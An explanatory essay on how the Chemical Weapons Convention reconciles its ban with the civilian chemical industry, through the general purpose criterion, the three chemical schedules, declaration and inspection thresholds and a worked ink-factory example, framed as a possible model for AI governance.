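# How the Chemical Weapons Convention accommodated the civilian chemical industry, and whether its design could work for AI

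## The chemical industry, the weapons and the treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention) is a treaty that bans chemical weapons. It opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. By July 2022 it had 193 States Parties (countries bound by it), which according to the United Nations (2022) held 98 per cent of the world's population. *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons* (Thränert and Tucker, 2007) describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of unconventional weapons and include a system for checking compliance. Many of the places its inspectors visit are ordinary commercial factories, because the chemicals used to make these weapons are also used to make paint, medicines and plastics.

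### What a chemical weapon is

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the Convention, defines chemical weapons more broadly than shells or bombs full of gas. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* describes a chemical weapon in lay terms as a chemical used to kill or harm on purpose through its toxicity. The definition also covers munitions built to release such a chemical and precursors, the chemicals that react to form a toxic agent, even when their owner stores these parts separately. Under the legal definition, the same chemical can be a weapon or a raw material, depending on the purpose for which someone holds it.

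The classic agents fall into four families. Choking agents such as chlorine and phosgene make the lungs fill with fluid. Blister agents such as mustard burn the skin, eyes and airways. Blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide stop cells from using oxygen. Nerve agents such as sarin and VX block an enzyme the nervous system needs, and high doses cause seizures and paralysis.

Chemical warfare on a modern scale began on 22 April 1915, when German forces released 168 metric tons of chlorine against the Allied trenches at Ypres in Belgium. According to Thränert and Tucker, gas caused about a million casualties in the First World War, more than 90,000 of them fatal. Gas casualties made up less than 3 per cent of the war's dead and wounded. Gas showed little strategic value, but its injuries were painful and often chronic, and people found it more repellent than weapons that killed far more.

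### Why an ordinary factory can make one

Chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide all served as weapons in that war, and all three are important ingredients of commercial products today. Specialists use the term dual-use for chemicals or equipment that have civilian uses but can also serve as weapons or help to make them. Some warfare agents, such as sarin, have virtually no peaceful use. But nearly all precursors, the chemicals used to make warfare agents, have legitimate uses in products such as pesticides, pharmaceuticals, plastics and paints, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. One solvent found in ballpoint pen ink is also a precursor of mustard agent.

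The equipment also overlaps, and sometimes the research does too. In 1936 a chemist at the German company IG Farben accidentally discovered the first nerve agent while looking for new pesticides. The German army developed it into a weapon under the name tabun.

Nuclear weapons require what the Office of Technology Assessment describes as a large, specialized and costly industrial base, whereas a country can make chemical agents with commercial equipment that is available almost anywhere. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors visit a relatively small number of civilian nuclear sites and mainly keep account of two materials, plutonium and enriched uranium. Inspectors checking a chemical weapons ban have no such short list of places or substances to watch. Satellites don't help much either, because a plant making a chemical agent may look from above like a plant making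 something else.

### The size of the industry

In 1993, when the United States had signed the Convention but not yet ratified it, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote a report for the intelligence committees of Congress, which wanted to know what the treaty would mean for American companies. According to the report, the United States had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants, with at least 25 in every state, and about a third of the world's production capacity. In 1991 the industry shipped products worth $292.3 billion and employed 846,400 people, with a payroll of $31 billion. It was also one of the few large American industries with a trade surplus. Net chemical exports were about $16 billion in 1992, when the country had an overall goods trade deficit of $96.3 billion.

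Worldwide, inspectors would need to be able to visit any of tens of thousands of plants. That figure covers the whole industry, including plants that have no duties under the Convention. But it leaves out many firms that do have duties, because the rules can also apply to companies that only process or consume certain chemicals.

Before the Chemical Weapons Convention, arms control treaties had required almost nothing of private business. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, let Soviet inspectors into two contractor-run plants in the United States. That was one of the more intrusive precedents the Convention's drafters had.

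### The gap in the Geneva Protocol

Diplomats had run into the dual-use problem long before, at a League of Nations conference on the arms trade in Geneva in 1925. Theodore Burton, an American senator, proposed a ban on exporting poison gas intended for war. The conference's military committee consulted chemists, physiologists and bacteriologists, and the proposal failed because of their answers, as Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) recounts. The committee's rapporteur reported that all the materials of chemical warfare were "in everyday use in peace industries". A professor in Paris saw very little difference between making medicines and making war gases. A professor in New York warned that a chemical factory could switch to making weapons "almost overnight", so any country with a strong chemical industry would frighten its neighbours.

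An export ban was also politically objectionable because it would have left countries without chemical plants unable to buy what producing countries could still make for themselves. The committee concluded that it could not control the trade and that the only real remedy was a universal promise not to use the weapons. That promise became the Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925.

The Protocol banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their development, production or stockpiling. It set up no inspectors and no body to investigate alleged violations. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) traces gaps in the ban on use to the treaty's wording. The parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", so the Protocol did not protect countries outside it, colonies or insurgent groups. It also worked like a contract, so once one side in a war broke it, the other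 was free to respond with gas. *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (U.S. Department of State) records that several governments, including the United Kingdom, France and the Soviet Union, stated this explicitly when they joined. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

Italy was a party to the Protocol but used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and nobody held it to account. Japan, which had not ratified the Protocol, used mustard gas during its invasion of Manchuria. Still, calling the Protocol a failure would be too harsh, because the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of gas and did not use them on the battlefield. It is hard to say how much the Protocol contributed to this restraint, and historians still argue over whether fear of retaliation, good protective equipment or moral scruple did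 more.

Stocks kept growing during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both built up vast quantities of nerve agent, and *Chemical Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives an estimate of 25 states developing a chemical weapons capability by the 1970s and 1980s. The Protocol's design more or less encouraged this, because when possession and retaliation are both legal, a cautious government keeps an arsenal in case its enemy breaks the rule. A ban that removed the arsenals would have to cover production, which raised the same problem of factories that the experts of 1925 had been unable to solve.

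### From the first talks to entry into force

Estimates of how long the Convention took to negotiate vary with the starting point. The UN's disarmament office says twelve years. John Walker, who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office from 1985, says about twenty in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (2022). The Federation of American Scientists' *cwc timeline* starts even earlier, on 15 August 1968, when chemical weapons went onto the agenda of the standing disarmament conference in Geneva.

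Sweden had pressed for that, according to NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by India's government office for the Convention. Biological weapons were on the same agenda, but the two subjects were soon separated. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It had no formal means of checking compliance, and it included a pledge to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. American and Soviet officials then worked out several ideas that ended up in the Chemical Weapons Convention, including controls on precursors, a permanent secretariat, routine inspections and "challenge" inspections at the request of a suspicious government.

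The negotiations moved faster from 1984. That April, George Bush, then US Vice President, presented a draft treaty in Geneva with mandatory challenge inspections. The timing mattered because a UN report on Iraqi chemical attacks in the war against Iran had come out one month earlier, as Paul Walker noted in a 2010 article for the Arms Control Association. From 1986 the chemical industry took an active part in the talks. In August 1987 the Soviet Union said it was willing to accept intrusive inspection, and in March 1988 newspapers around the world published photographs of a gas attack on civilians in northern Iraq. Governments began trial inspections of industrial and military sites late that year.

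The United States also lowered its standard for verification. In 1984 Bush had told the negotiators that no sensible government signs a treaty unless it can verify that it is getting what it contracted for. In September 1989, by then President, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would accept a level of verification "that gives us confidence to go forward". This was a large but realistic concession, because so many plants could make an agent that a treaty requiring certainty would probably never have been signed.

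The end of the Cold War and the 1991 Gulf War, in which American and allied troops faced an Iraqi army that had used gas before, gave negotiators the chance to finish the Convention. Many developing countries cared most about free trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes, and the industrial countries made some concessions to them. The United States had wanted to keep a reserve stockpile and the right to retaliate in kind, but it dropped both demands. This closed the gap in the Geneva Protocol, because States Parties to the Convention promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", even in retaliation.

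The Geneva conference adopted the text on 3 September 1992. The Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed within two days. It needed 65 ratifications to take effect, and Hungary provided the 65th on 31 October 1996. It entered into force 180 days later with 87 States Parties.

### Two halves and two levels of administration

One half of the Convention is disarmament, which is a finite task. States Parties that own chemical weapons must declare and destroy them, along with the factories built to make them, though they may convert some of the factories to civilian use instead. The original deadline was ten years from entry into force, with a possible extension of up to five more.

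The other half, making sure that nobody builds new weapons, has none. For this purpose, the Convention places reporting duties and inspections on the civilian chemical industry. These checks do not cover every danger. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* lists several ways the weapons could return, through state programmes, terrorist or criminal groups and even lone individuals, and some would need only a small laboratory or a house. Industry inspections mainly address the misuse of existing chemical plants, which is the route that matters for military quantities.

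The OPCW administers the Convention internationally. Its staff body, the Technical Secretariat, compiles data on chemical plants and sends out inspectors. Each State Party must also set up a National Authority, a government office that collects data from firms, passes it to the OPCW and makes sure that inspections take place. This office is necessary because the Convention binds governments and not companies. For a paint manufacturer in Ohio, the obligations come from an American law, which Congress had to pass before the treaty could work inside the United States. Every State Party has the same duties to report and accept inspection, whether or not it ever owned chemical weapons.

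### The design problem

The industry rules were meant to remove the chemical industry's military potential without interfering with its business, and these aims conflicted. A government that planned to cheat could hide weapons production in a legitimate plant, and a company could conceivably do the same for a foreign buyer without its own government's knowledge. Inspections would reassure nobody if firms could choose what inspectors saw.

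But the more inspectors saw, the more confidential information they might take away. The inspection teams would be multinational, and the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that they would include people from countries whose companies competed with the firm under inspection. For many chemical companies, the valuable information is the process, including the order of steps, the temperatures and the catalyst. An inspector might want to see some of those same details to judge whether a production line could make, or had made, something else. Reporting also had costs, which would weigh more heavily on small firms. No country would accept rules that burdened its own industry more than its rivals'.

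The negotiators spent several years on the inspection rules alone. The rules had to let an inspector check a pesticide plant and be reasonably sure that it was not making nerve agent, without learning how to make the pesticide.

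## A ban defined by purpose

The negotiators dealt with the dual-use problem in the first two articles of the Convention, mainly in Article II. Article I lists what a State Party may not do with chemical weapons, and Article II defines a chemical weapon.

### The prohibited acts

Article I, reproduced in full on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Obligations* page, covers chemical weapons from development to destruction. A State Party may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or use them, transfer them to anyone, directly or indirectly, or make military preparations to use them. It also may not assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do these things, so a government that knowingly helps a foreign weapons programme buy precursors breaks the treaty even if it has never owned a weapon. Each State Party must also destroy its existing weapons, including any it abandoned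 in another country.

### The definition, step by step

Article II of the Convention defines a chemical as toxic if its chemical action on life processes can kill people or animals, temporarily incapacitate them or permanently harm them. Household bleach, strong painkillers and nerve agents all meet this definition. It covers chemicals of any origin, including poisons from living things, such as ricin from castor beans. Harm to plants alone does not count, so a herbicide falls outside the definition unless someone uses it to hurt people or animals. However, the Convention's preamble recognises a separate prohibition on herbicides as a method of warfare.

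Precursors count at any stage of production and by whatever method. Read literally, that includes ordinary industrial reagents several steps away from any poison.

So far, the definition takes in a large part of the chemical industry's catalogue. Then comes the exception that lets most of it out again. A toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. The treaty's own term for a permitted purpose is a "purpose not prohibited", and there are four kinds:

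- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military purposes that have nothing to do with chemical weapons and do not use toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuelling a rocket with a poisonous propellant
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The negative wording is deliberate. *What is a chemical weapon? When is chlorine a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 post on the disarmament blog The Trench, points out that prohibition is the treaty's default condition. The Convention forbids any purpose outside the four permitted kinds, rather than listing forbidden purposes and leaving gaps that a lawyer could exploit.

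The quantity of a chemical must also fit its permitted purpose. A government may sincerely want a nerve agent for testing gas masks, but if it holds forty tonnes, far more than testing requires, the stock is a chemical weapon.

Under Article II, munitions and related equipment are chemical weapons only if someone designed them specifically for chemical attack. An ordinary crop sprayer is not a chemical weapon on this wording, though the liquid in its tank may be. The OPCW's own guide goes somewhat further and includes civilian items once someone uses them, or intends to use them, for chemical weapons.

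The Convention defines a "chemical weapons production facility" as any plant designed, built or used since 1946 to fill chemical weapons or to carry out the last stage of making certain chemicals. These are the chemicals on the most dangerous of its three lists, plus any other potential weapon for which a country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. A state that owns such a facility must declare it and either destroy or convert it. This definition matters a great deal to industry, since a pesticide plant does not fall under it merely because it could switch to making nerve agent. Article II also exempts a plant where a warfare chemical forms as an unavoidable by-product, as long as the chemical is no more than 3 per cent of total output and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

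### Chlorine at the waterworks

Chlorine is a toxic chemical that was used as a weapon at Ypres, yet the world produces, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to the post on The Trench. Suppose a waterworks keeps a few weeks' supply in steel cylinders to disinfect drinking water. Under the purpose criterion, that chlorine is not legally a chemical weapon, because its purpose is peaceful and both the amount and the form of storage fit that purpose.

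If a militia takes one of the cylinders and plans to gas a village with it, the exception no longer applies. The chlorine becomes a chemical weapon before anyone releases it, even though the gas and the cylinder have not changed.

Armed groups have done more or less this. EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990* recounts that in 1990 the Tamil Tigers, a separatist force in Sri Lanka, ran low on conventional munitions and attacked an army fort with chlorine from a nearby paper mill. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq later seized lorries carrying chlorine to Baghdad for water purification and rigged them with explosives. The blasts destroyed most of the gas, so few people were exposed to it, and the attacks stopped when the Iraqi government halted the shipments. In both cases the attackers changed the purpose of an industrial product and did not develop or produce anything themselves.

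Chlorine appears on none of the Convention's three lists of chemicals, which exist to organise reporting and inspection. The Trench's post gives two reasons. The volumes in trade were too large for any inspection system, and no negotiator in the late 1980s or early 1990s believed that anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again, though attackers in Syria later did. Its absence from the lists does not make chlorine lawful as a weapon, because the annex containing them states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

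### What industry and the ban each gained

For chemical firms, the criterion meant that the treaty banned no useful chemical outright. A ban that only listed substances would have had to either include chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, shutting down whole branches of manufacturing, or omit them and leave three proven weapons legal. Even the agents on the strictest list are allowed in small amounts, under close supervision, for purposes such as research or protection against chemical weapons.

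Because the ban is defined by purpose, it covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. A list can include only chemicals its drafters know about, and a weapons chemist could get around it by slightly altering a listed molecule. The general purpose criterion applies to any chemical, so a new poison is a chemical weapon from the moment someone makes it for a forbidden purpose.

According to The Trench's post, Russia tends to emphasise the lists over the criterion, and this influences some of its positions, including on chlorine. This emphasis is hard to reconcile with the annex's statement about what the lists are for.

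### Evidence of purpose

The rule requires somebody to establish a purpose, which an inspector can't do from chemical samples alone. UNDRR's *Chemical Warfare Agents*, a hazard profile from the UN's disaster risk office, notes that governments cannot always agree on whether a given programme is defensive, and so permitted, or offensive. Protective research is awkward to classify because a laboratory that tests gas masks and one that is starting a weapons programme may both need small amounts of real agent.

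Governments have to infer purpose from what they can observe, such as quantity, location, packaging and the holder's conduct. In *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* (June 1994), Chayes, Meselson and Smith imagined a stockpile of howitzer shells full of tear gas and checked it against the four permitted purposes. Industry and medicine have no use for howitzer shells. Protective training might justify a few, to get troops used to contaminated air, but not a stockpile. They found no obvious military use other than chemical attack, and police forces do not fire howitzers. The stockpile is therefore a chemical weapon, whatever purpose its owner claims. The same tear gas in hand-thrown canisters at a police station would be lawful.

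That example is easy because the packaging shows the owner's purpose. Bulk liquid in a tank at a chemical plant is much harder to judge, because the tank would look the same whether the purpose was permitted or banned. An ink manufacturer that bought ten times as much mustard precursor as its ink required would need to explain the purchase, but it might be reselling the surplus innocently. An investigator would then need to check the company's sales records, its customers and probably its history. A similar rule for AI would need evidence of purpose comparable to tonnage and packaging.

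Chayes and colleagues also argued that no state can be the sole judge of its own purposes, since each could then read "medical" or "law enforcement" so broadly that the purpose criterion would restrict little. They were particularly worried about law enforcement. The Convention makes states declare which chemicals they hold for riot control, but a state that holds a chemical for another law enforcement purpose need not declare it.

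### Tear gas and "method of warfare"

Article II defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals not listed in the Convention's schedules that rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects in people. These effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use the agents, for example against rioters, but under Article I each State Party undertakes not to use them "as a method of warfare".

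Chayes and colleagues think the drafters wrote this separate clause because the United States had held that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas in war at all, and the other negotiators wanted to prevent the same argument about the new treaty. But the clause led to another argument. In 1994 the American ambassador to the disarmament talks told the Senate that riot control agents were not themselves chemical weapons and that the Convention prohibited only their use in warfare. On that view, a state could legally build and keep the howitzer shells as long as it never fired them.

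Chayes and colleagues replied that the general purpose criterion covers riot control agents under the Convention's own definitions. These agents temporarily incapacitate people, the Convention defines any chemical that does so as toxic, and the criterion applies to every toxic chemical. This seems the better reading of the text. It also avoids repeating a weakness of the Geneva Protocol, which did not ban stockpiling.

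The Convention doesn't define "method of warfare", so neither side could cite a definition. An American executive order allowed troops to use riot control agents "in defensive military modes to save lives" and gave examples. The three scholars tested each example against a rule they proposed, under which any use against enemy combatants is a method of warfare, and so is use against non-combatants if it serves a specific military objective.

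By this standard, guards may use tear gas on rioting prisoners of war, who are no longer combatants. Troops may not use it on enemy soldiers hiding behind civilians, even to spare the civilians, because removing the enemy's cover is a military gain. Convoys behind the lines may use it against bandits or a civil disturbance, but not against guerrillas fighting in the war. Whether troops may use it to rescue a downed aircrew depends on whose territory it is and who is obstructing the rescue.

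The ban on using tear gas against soldiers hiding among civilians is the hardest of these results to accept, because the alternative may be gunfire. The scholars answered that people disabled by gas cannot easily take shelter, and that an exception for humane uses would invite misuse and escalation. Their proposals had no legal force, so a government that preferred a looser reading could still argue for one.

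### The 2021 decision on sedatives in the air

The law enforcement gap that Chayes and colleagues had described became a practical issue with chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as the opioid fentanyl. In 2002 Russian forces used such chemicals to end a siege at a Moscow theatre, and 129 hostages died, according to a US State Department statement carried by LatestLY. The United States had long suspected some countries of using the law enforcement exception to hide weapons research, and a later State Department compliance report names Iran and Russia.

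The Conference of the States Parties, in which every OPCW member has a vote, settled part of the question on 1 December 2021. It decided by 85 votes to 10 that spraying central nervous system-acting chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021).

The reasons came largely from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. These chemicals do not qualify as riot control agents, because they act mainly on the brain and their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation. Doctors consider fentanyl safe under controlled medical conditions, but OPCW (2021) explained that the safety margin can be very low in an aerosol. The cloud spreads unevenly, people respond differently, and police need a strong dose to make everyone in a room collapse quickly. Some past uses had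 caused permanent harm and death.

The decision covers only aerosols used in law enforcement, so hospitals can go on using the same substances. The Conference also tied its understanding to the current state of science and asked the advisory board to keep reviewing it. Chayes and colleagues had wanted a stricter rule in 1994. Except for executions, they would have limited law enforcement to chemicals that meet the definition of a riot control agent, however they were delivered.

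Russia voted against the decision. According to the Russian news agency TASS, its envoy objected that the text did not specify which chemicals it banned and that about 10,000 such substances had uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. This objection mostly misses the point of a purpose rule, because the decision forbids only one way of using the chemicals. A Russian paper from 2020, quoted in slides by Dando (2020), made a stronger case. It called for definitions of key terms, including "central nervous system-acting chemicals" and "law enforcement purposes", and for a formal amendment to Article II. The 2021 text still does not precisely define either term, and fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members voted for it. But states had always had to show that the type of chemical fitted the purpose, and the Conference could reasonably say that it was applying this test to one type.

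### A thumb burn in Pennsylvania

Congress wrote the Convention's prohibitions into American criminal law in 1998, with a statute that essentially copied the treaty's definitions. During the ratification debate, senators had worried mainly about inspections of American businesses and whether other countries would disarm. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that they attached many pages of conditions to their consent, none of which concerned the criminal penalties.

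The US Supreme Court considered the reach of this definition in *Bond v. United States* in June 2014. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, had learned that her husband had fathered her closest friend's child. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought potassium dichromate on Amazon and spread the two chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob at least 24 times. Both can kill in high enough doses, though everyone agreed that Bond only wanted to cause a rash. The friend's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal and was sentenced to six years in prison.

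On a literal reading, the prosecutors had a good case, since the chemicals were toxic and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. But all nine justices voted to overturn the conviction, for two different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that the statute did not cover what Bond had done. American states normally prosecute local crimes, and the majority would not read the statute so broadly without a clear sign that Congress meant to change that. They found none, and Pennsylvania's laws against assault were sufficient. Roberts added that no ordinary speaker would call Bond's powders a chemical weapon, and that under the government's reading any parent who considered killing the goldfish with vinegar would be a criminal. He allowed, however, that the same two chemicals might be chemical weapons if someone used them to poison a city's water supply.

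Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond and would have held that Congress had no constitutional power to punish her under it. He argued that when a law defines a term, the term's ordinary meaning is irrelevant. He complained that the majority had made a broad statute "broad and unintelligible", since people would now have to guess which poisons and circumstances it covered.

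The Court doubted that the Convention had anything to do with such an assault, but it expressly declined to interpret the treaty. Its ruling therefore narrows an American statute, but not the general purpose criterion. Rietiker (2014), in *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court*, argued that Bond's conduct clearly falls under the Convention, which applies in peacetime as well as in war. He also thought the prosecution disproportionate, and saw no conflict, because the treaty requires states to outlaw such acts but lets prosecutors decide which cases to bring. He hoped courts would not use the ruling to exclude more serious crimes committed outside war, such as throwing acid at women.

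## Three lists of chemicals and what firms must declare

A ban defined by purpose gives inspectors no starting point, because almost every chemical plant holds something toxic for a peaceful reason. The Convention's Annex on Chemicals provides one in the form of three lists, called schedules. A much longer Verification Annex sets out what governments must report about the chemicals on each list and which plants the OPCW may visit. It also covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the annexes have the same legal force as the articles, so a country that accepts the ban must also accept the reporting rules.

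### Danger and civilian use

A chemical's place on the lists depends on how much danger it poses to the treaty's aim and how much civilian industry uses it. Under the criteria in OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have little or no permitted use and have either served as weapons or pose a high risk of doing so. A chemical can pose a high risk because it is extremely toxic, has a structure close to that of a listed agent, or is the last precursor to one. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin and VX, mustard agents, and two poisons made by living things, ricin and saxitoxin.

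Schedule 2 chemicals pose a "significant risk", but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Part A contains a few toxic chemicals. Part B contains precursors, including thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink that can also be used to make mustard agent. Schedule 3 chemicals pose only "a risk", and industry may make them in large quantities. The drafters also used different verbs to grade the danger. The toxicity of a Schedule 1 chemical "would" enable its use as a weapon, that of a Schedule 2 chemical "could", and that of a Schedule 3 chemical "might".

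These criteria are factors to weigh, and they can conflict. Phosgene is in Schedule 3 because plastics manufacturers need it in enormous amounts. If danger were the only criterion, it would be in Schedule 1, since armies used it widely in the First World War. Hydrogen cyanide is also in Schedule 3, for much the same reason.

The Convention sets lighter rules for some proven weapons, such as phosgene, because factories use them in large quantities. One justification is that reports about these chemicals are less informative. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to own sarin, so an unexplained kilogram is alarming. But a plant with a thousand tonnes of phosgene probably makes plastics, and knowing the exact figure would hardly change anyone's opinion of the plant.

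Measurement error also limits what strict reporting rules can achieve. If a plant makes 50,000 tonnes of a chemical a year and its meters are accurate to 0.1 per cent, its books could be wrong by 50 tonnes without anyone cheating, so an audit could not find a small diversion. Strict rules would cost the most for the chemicals with the most users. The lighter treatment of Schedule 3 therefore accepts some risk in exchange for a system that industry can tolerate.

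### The thresholds

The table gives the annual quantities above which a State Party must declare a site and those above which the OPCW may inspect it. A "discrete organic chemical" is, roughly, any identifiable carbon compound except the simplest, such as carbon dioxide and metal carbonates.

| Category | Typical contents | Declaration required above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
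| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard agents, ricin | Any production at a state's main small-scale facility or its one extra facility for protective work; 100 g at other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | Same as for declaration |
| Schedule 2, Part A | A few toxic chemicals, such as the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg of BZ; 100 kg of any other | 10 kg of BZ; 1 tonne of any other |
| Schedule 2, Part B | Precursors with modest civilian use, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
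| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and high-volume precursors | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other chemical production facilities | Plants making unlisted organic chemicals for products such as medicines, pesticides and dyes | 200 tonnes in total at one site, or 30 tonnes at one plant of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes by either measure |

The declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals are one-tenth of the inspection thresholds, according to UK government guidance (2025). The OPCW therefore learns about a growing plant before it is large enough to justify a visit, but it cannot send a routine inspection until the plant exceeds the higher threshold. A factory between the two thresholds can still use a nontrivial amount of a mustard precursor, such as nine tonnes of thiodiglycol a year.

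A Schedule 2 site must report when it produces, processes or consumes a listed chemical. For Schedule 3, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII* requires a site declaration only for production, so a factory can buy and use thousands of tonnes of phosgene without having to declare the site under Schedule 3. Schedule 3 producers report their output in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes or 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes, whereas Schedule 2 sites give actual totals.

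Other chemical production facilities report the least. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX* requires each site's name, owner, address, main activities, approximate number of relevant plants, and the range its output falls in, but not which chemicals it makes. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons, such as many fuel refineries, are exempt.

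This last category is meant to find facilities "capable of producing chemical warfare agents or precursors", according to an American regulation in the Federal Register (1999). UK government guidance for inspected firms (2016) also refers to these plants' versatility. A plant that makes a new medicine this year and a dye ingredient the next may never have handled a listed chemical, but it could switch to one more easily than a plant built around a single bulk product.

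The treaty's drafters set a lower threshold of 30 tonnes for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because these elements are common in warfare agents. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulphur, and mustard agent contains sulphur. Many pesticides and medicines contain them too, and a plant that already works with these elements is more likely to have suitable equipment and staff who know the chemistry. Above 30 tonnes, the site must only be declared. It becomes open to inspection when one of its plants makes more than 200 tonnes of such a chemical, or when the whole site makes more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals.

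### One tonne for a whole country

Schedule 1 is the only list with a fixed limit on how much a country may have. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI* limits each State Party to one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined at any time, shared among all its laboratories. A country may also acquire no more than one tonne in a year, whether it makes the chemicals, imports them or takes them from old weapons stocks. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, whereas the general rule also permits ordinary industry and farming. Even below one tonne, the amount must fit the purpose.

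The Convention also restricts where production takes place and what equipment is used. Most production must take place at one government-approved site, the "single small-scale facility". No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and production lines may not run continuously. These limits make it harder for a government to quickly turn a legal laboratory into an arms factory. One other facility may produce up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and research, medical and pharmaceutical facilities may produce up to 10 kg a year each.

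A state must tell the OPCW about a new facility at least 180 days before it starts work, and for the single small-scale facility it must also send an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams. States do not have to declare university and hospital laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine. This exemption keeps cancer researchers out of the system, but as a result the OPCW does not learn about many small amounts of very toxic material.

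Governments have to enforce the ceiling at home. Britain does so through licences, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025 it licensed 11 organisations to work with Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, and only two of them were allowed to produce any. Britain's single small-scale facility is at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory.

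A tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people, but the ceiling keeps legal holdings far below the size of a military arsenal. The states that declared chemical weapons stockpiles had more than 70,000 tonnes in the most dangerous category, according to OPCW (2025).

### A year at an ink factory

A hypothetical ink factory in the north of England buys thiodiglycol from a German supplier and blends it into ink. Under the treaty, this is "processing", because blending is a physical step that leaves the chemical intact. Turning thiodiglycol into another chemical would be "consumption". Both count towards the Schedule 2 threshold for declarations.

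In 2024 the factory blends 600 kg of thiodiglycol, which is below the one-tonne threshold, and the OPCW receives no declaration about the site. But each State Party must also send the OPCW national totals, known as aggregate national data, for every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical. Britain sets no minimum quantity for these totals, so the factory still reports its 600 kg to the British National Authority, part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The government adds this to the amounts other firms report and sends the OPCW a single figure for thiodiglycol.

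In April 2025 a printing company places a large order, and the factory now expects to use three tonnes during the year. The forecast for 2025 that Britain sent to the OPCW the previous autumn did not include the factory. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII* allows a state to add activities after its forecast, but the state must declare them at least five days before they begin. The manager must contact the National Authority before starting the new production run. If the firm reported only after the year ended, Britain would already have breached the five-day deadline.

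From then on the factory keeps a running account of its thiodiglycol. It records deliveries, the weight that goes into each batch, imports and any exports. It would be sensible to measure its stock at the start and end of the year too. The treaty does not require those stock figures in a Schedule 2 declaration, but without them the factory could not easily explain why it bought four tonnes and used three.

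By autumn the company is planning for 2026 and expects to use 12 tonnes. States must send their forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 sites at least 60 days before the new year, which for 2026 meant by 1 November 2025. Britain sent its forecast on 23 September. Firms therefore have to give the National Authority their numbers before the state files its forecast, when next year's sales may be little more than a guess.

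That forecast puts the site above the ten-tonne threshold. Because the inspection rule covers expected quantities as well as past ones, the factory becomes open to routine inspection before it has used any thiodiglycol. The OPCW can then send a team to check that the site is not making any Schedule 1 chemical, that its use of thiodiglycol matches the declaration, and that none has been diverted to a prohibited purpose.

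States must submit the full report on 2025 within 90 days of the end of the year, so the deadline was 31 March 2026. The British declaration gives the factory's name, owner and address, and the building where the blending takes place. It also covers the plant's main activities and whether the plant handles anything besides thiodiglycol. For the chemical itself, it gives the registry number that identifies it and the tonnages processed, imported and exported in 2025. The factory must also state why it processed the chemical, including the type of product, which here is ink.

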